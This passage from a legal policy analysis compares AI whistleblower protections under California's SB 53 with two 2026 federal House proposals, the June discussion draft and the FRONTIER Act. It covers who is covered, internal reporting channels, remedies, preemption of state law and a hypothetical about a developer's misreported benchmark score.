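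Compensation for whistleblowers is less certain, because the chapter mentions attorney's fees but not damages or back pay. LawAI reads the wider Labor Code as entitling whistleblowers to damages. If a court disagreed, workers who had reported a danger that broke no law would be most affected, because California's general whistleblower statute would not cover them either.

### The anonymous internal channel

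Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report dangers and violations anonymously. The developer must give the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. A middle manager therefore cannot easily keep a warning from senior leadership, and an employee who sees no progress after several updates can go to the Attorney General.

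An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI describes how a worker could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and then have no claim under the new chapter when her employer punishes her. If only a small safety team can use the channel, the details of a report may be enough to identify its author, and the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to find out who she is. The law also does not stop a company from putting its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge of the channel.

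### Protection for other employees

Labor Code section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, still protects employees outside the covered group. It applies to employees in any industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a violation of law. They may disclose it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to another employee who can investigate or correct the violation.

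SB 53 expressly preserves this right and makes it much more useful by imposing new legal duties on developers. An accountant or a recruiter at a frontier developer can now report that the company hid a critical safety incident or misled the public about a catastrophic risk. They can also report to OES, because it is a government agency. LawAI considers this increase in reportable issues SB 53's major success. But section 1102.5 does not cover contractors or protect an employee who reports a danger without reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

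Newsom's experts had observed that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy could be clearly risky without breaking any law. SB 53 closes that gap for large frontier developers by making it unlawful for them to violate their published frameworks. LawAI had wanted whistleblower protection to depend on the danger, not on company policy, but the signed law takes that approach only for covered employees. For everyone else, protection depends partly on what the company has promised. The framework must address ten topics, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the Act doesn't specify how much a company must do about any of them.

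### The hypothetical case under SB 53

The contractor who reported the understated benchmark score would probably have no protection, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers her unless she had worked full-time for the developer for so long that a court would treat her as an employee. The ban on restrictive contracts would not help with her confidentiality clause either. The billing employee would be better protected, even though she is almost certainly not a covered employee under SB 53. SB 53 does not require monthly test reports, but a frontier developer that knowingly gave the state a false score for a biological-weapons capability would probably be making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting the false score to the Attorney General, OES or her manager if she had reasonable grounds for her suspicion. She would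 have no protection if she reported only that the model seemed dangerous.

### The dispute over the law

Critics of the September amendments object mainly to the exclusion of some people from the protections. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower coverage was "concerning." In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the internal channel and the workplace notices but criticized the narrow class of workers covered and the unclear remedies.

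Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended its limited coverage. He argued that protecting too many people would lead to more misuse of the protections, and that companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets. This is a weak reason to exclude contractors, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and inside the company, not to the press or competitors, and a contractor who tests a model already knows its secrets.

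The harm threshold is also in dispute. A covered employee may report a danger before anyone is hurt, and she needs reasonable cause, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, however, said a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The newspaper misread the law when it reported that employees are generally protected only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but they help determine who is a covered employee and what a developer must report.

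Rosenberg's underlying complaint is sound, though. An employee may be sure that a safeguard is failing but not know whether 20 people or 200 could die. The threshold is therefore most likely to silence careful employees, who know how uncertain their estimates are. LawAI notes that New York's whistleblower law covers a danger of significant harm to even one person. It also notes that under SB 53, hundreds of deaths from the same model might not count if they happened separately, and a cyberattack directed by a human does not count at any scale.

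On the other side, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that the bill rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry and would create confusion. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, they wrote that researchers often disagree about what is risky, so employers need a bright line, and that existing law supplies one by protecting reports of illegal acts. They have a point about vagueness, since "specific and substantial danger" leaves room for honest disagreement. But the existing laws they cited do not cover the dangers the bill addresses. One was a state law on unsafe working conditions, and another was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects reports of fraud against investors.

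Penalties are the law's weakest part. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation of the transparency rules, but the state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so any real deterrent would have to come from the worker's own lawsuit.

### The law in operation

LawAI argues that SB 53 makes an ill-defined group of employees responsible for reporting catastrophic risks, because companies have no duty to report a danger until it becomes an incident. Much then depends on the officials who receive the reports. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks. LawAI wants both state offices to acquire technical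 expertise and work closely together. Under the RAAIA, by contrast, FAISA could have refused the company a permit.

From January 1, 2027, the Act requires the Attorney General to publish an annual report with anonymized totals of the whistleblower reports that the office has reviewed. It required no official figures in its first year. The totals will include only reports that covered employees make under the new chapter. For example, the Attorney General does not have to count a report that a billing engineer makes under section 1102.5 about a false safety statement.

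## The federal frontier AI bills of 2026

Two proposals in the House of Representatives would move the regulation of frontier AI from the states to the federal government. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first on June 4, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. This bill omits the draft's whistleblower section.

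### Section 113 of the June draft

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), copies most of the AIWPA into its section 113. It covers the same employees and contractors, allows reports to the same recipients, and keeps the same complaint procedure, remedies and ban on contractual waivers. It even keeps the AIWPA's confusing time limits for lawsuits.

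The draft differs from the AIWPA on what a worker may report. It does not list security vulnerabilities as a separate category. It limits an "AI violation" to a breach of federal law related to AI and drops the clause about failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger.

In place of that clause, section 113 protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' whistleblower statute. Those paragraphs protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or who refuse an order to break the law. If the cross-reference extends these protections to private workers, the draft is stronger than the AIWPA, because a worker could report a danger without assessing her employer's response to it.

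An employer would answer that the two paragraphs protect only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. But federal employees already have that protection, so the cross-reference would do almost nothing, and courts usually avoid readings that leave words without effect. The wider reading is awkward too, because the paragraphs also cover gross mismanagement and nothing limits the cross-reference to AI. A hotel clerk who complained to Congress about a badly run hotel could claim protection under an AI law. The worker probably has the better argument, but before reporting she could not be sure that the law protected her.

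The Cato Institute calls the draft's protections narrower than those in similar state proposals, while an analysis on an online forum calls them strong and industry-wide. Section 113 protects contractors and billing staff, whom SB 53 leaves out, so the forum analysis is right about who is covered. Cato is right that the definition of an AI violation is narrower, because it includes only lawbreaking. Whether the section as a whole gives narrower protection for reporting dangers depends on how a court reads the cross-reference.

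*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, presents the draft as raising state whistleblower laws to a national standard. This is only partly accurate. Unlike SB 53, Section 113 has no anonymous internal reporting channel, no required notice of workers' rights and no ban on writing restrictive contracts.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The bill omits the draft's Section 113. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22, does not protect any worker from retaliation, offer a remedy or override a confidentiality agreement. It addresses only what a worker could report and to whom, and only in part, by allowing any member of the public to confidentially report a critical safety incident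 to the Commerce Department.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office does not mention whistleblowers or explain why the bill omits protections for them. Obernolte also leads the House version of the AIWPA, so he may have expected to pass the protections separately, but that is a guess.

### Duties whose breach a worker could report

Protecting workers who report lawbreaking is only useful if there are laws that a developer might break. The RAAIA would have created these mainly through permit requirements. The two 2026 proposals rely on disclosure and audits, and both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

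| Duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Publish a report with each new model | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $50 million | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the government | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
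| Undergo an outside audit of compliance | Every six months | Every year |
| Undergo an outside assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | Every six months | At least every six months, for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Send the government summaries of risks from internal use | No fixed schedule | Normally every three months |

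The duty to follow a published framework would help workers most. A company that broke its own safety promises would also break federal law, so an employee could report the breach under section 113 without showing that anyone was in danger. The duty would also help an engineer who finds that outsiders could copy a model's weights, because the framework must cover cybersecurity.

The June draft counts any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. An employee could therefore report a company for concealing a failed safeguard. The FRONTIER Act drops that category. Its list of incidents is close to SB 53's, except that stolen weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt.

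The June draft's sections on transparency and audits would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If they expired, workers would still be protected under Section 113, which has no expiry date, but there would be far fewer federal duties that their reports could help enforce.

Audits would also put more outsiders in a position to see wrongdoing. Under both proposals, the government would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers' safeguards, with access to unredacted records. Section 113 would protect a staff member who reported that her firm had knowingly softened its findings. It would probably not protect her from retaliation by the developer, which pays her firm but does not employ her. The AIWPA has the same gap, but these proposals would also create the jobs affected by it.

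### What officials could do with a report

The June draft relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. CAISI's current budget is $15 million, according to Trahan's office, and the draft would authorize $100 million a year. CAISI's director would have to review incident reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public, including workers.

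If a worker's report looked credible, the director could order an extra audit of a large developer. CAISI could then refer the findings to the Attorney General, who could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Because CAISI would make binding rules for auditors, it would probably count as a regulatory agency under section 113. The AIWPA does not make clear whether testing offices count as regulatory agencies.

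The draft bars governments from regulating AI organizations using information that those organizations share with CAISI under its general duties. The bar does not appear to cover information from individuals, so officials might be able to act on an employee's report when they could not act on the same facts from her employer.

However, CAISI could not stop a training run. FAISA could have refused a permit, so a developer would have had to justify a run before starting it. Under the June draft, the developer can start without a permit, and the government has to find any problems afterward.

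The FRONTIER Act goes further by giving CAISI's role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order could last 45 days and would not need a technical assessment first. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violators could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The suspension power is still much narrower than a permit system, because it applies only in emergencies and the Secretary has to justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing.

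An insider's evidence could be the quickest way to justify a provisional order. But at the hearing the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied." The bill does not reconcile this rule with its promise of confidential reporting. If only three people had access to the data in a report, the developer could probably identify the sender, and nothing in the bill would stop the developer from firing her.

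### Which state protections would survive

Both proposals would preempt, or override, some state laws. Section 121 of the June draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempts generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and rules about what happens once a model is deployed.

SB 53's framework duty would largely fall under this clause, since it concerns how companies assess and manage models before release. The law's whistleblower chapter is harder to classify. It applies only to frontier developers, so it could not escape preemption as general employment law. But it regulates how a company treats its staff, not how it builds a model, so on an ordinary reading section 121 would not cover it. A developer could argue otherwise by citing the Q&A from Trahan's office, which lists whistleblower protection among the standards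 that belong at the federal level. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, and California could then enforce any displaced provisions.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, which suggests that the preemption would reach existing laws despite the word "new."

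Retaliation is not one of the three areas, so SB 53's bans on retaliation and restrictive contracts would probably survive. Its requirement for an anonymous reporting channel is less likely to survive, because Section 9 covers a developer's disclosures to any "other person" about how it manages catastrophic risk. The monthly update that SB 53 requires for an employee who reports anonymously could count as such a disclosure.

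Even if the whole chapter survived, it would protect fewer reports if federal law displaced most of SB 53's duties. A covered employee would have few violations of the Act left to report and would be protected mainly for reporting catastrophic danger. Other employees would still have section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, which both proposals leave in place. That section also covers violations of federal law, so it would protect them if they reported a breach of the new federal duties.

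Both proposals, however, give developers at least a year after enactment to publish a framework, and neither delays preemption. During that time, California could not enforce its own framework rule, and no federal rule would yet have replaced it.

### The case for and against one standard

The sponsors want to spare developers a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give them "clear rules of the road," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In defense of the June draft, Trahan's office argues that a single standard can have more than one enforcer. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers themselves, an arrangement the FRONTIER Act keeps. Trahan's office also argues that the June draft's three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject,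 but that argument does not apply to the FRONTIER Act.

The case against preemption is that states can now add protections as they learn about new dangers, but under a federal ceiling they would have to wait for Congress. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the June draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

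The argument for uniformity is weaker for whistleblower law than for testing or audits, because a developer can follow the most protective state's retaliation rules everywhere without changing its models. In return for preemption, section 113 of the June draft would have covered workers in every state, most of which have no AI-specific protection. The FRONTIER Act removes that coverage and makes the preemption permanent.

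### The hypothetical case under the FRONTIER Act

The contractor who reported the understated benchmark score would have no claim under the FRONTIER Act for her lost contract, and the bill would not override her confidentiality clause. What she reported is also largely outside the bill's scope. A hidden score is not a critical safety incident, and the bill's ban on false statements covers only the public report that accompanies a model's release, and this model is still in training. She could rely on the general federal law against false statements to the government, and the Commerce Department could order a new assessment if the developer were in the largest category. The June draft would have protected her because it covers contractors and she had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation of federal law related to AI.

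If the billing employee worked in California, section 1102.5 would still protect her. In another state, she might have to rely on that state's public-policy exception, because the FRONTIER Act would not protect her. The June draft would have given her the same federal protection in every state.

### Status

Neither proposal is law. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was little consensus in Congress that month and that the president still opposed regulation.

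The November elections improved the prospects for a federal standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, argues that the new Congress could pass one, though she does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. The main obstacle is still the presidential veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would still have to survive a veto from an administration that favors light regulation. Like the AIWPA, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January, and its sponsors could restore section 113 if they reintroduce it. The only federal whistleblower text to follow the June draft is Grassley and Coons's amendment to the defense bill, which would protect workers without preempting state law.
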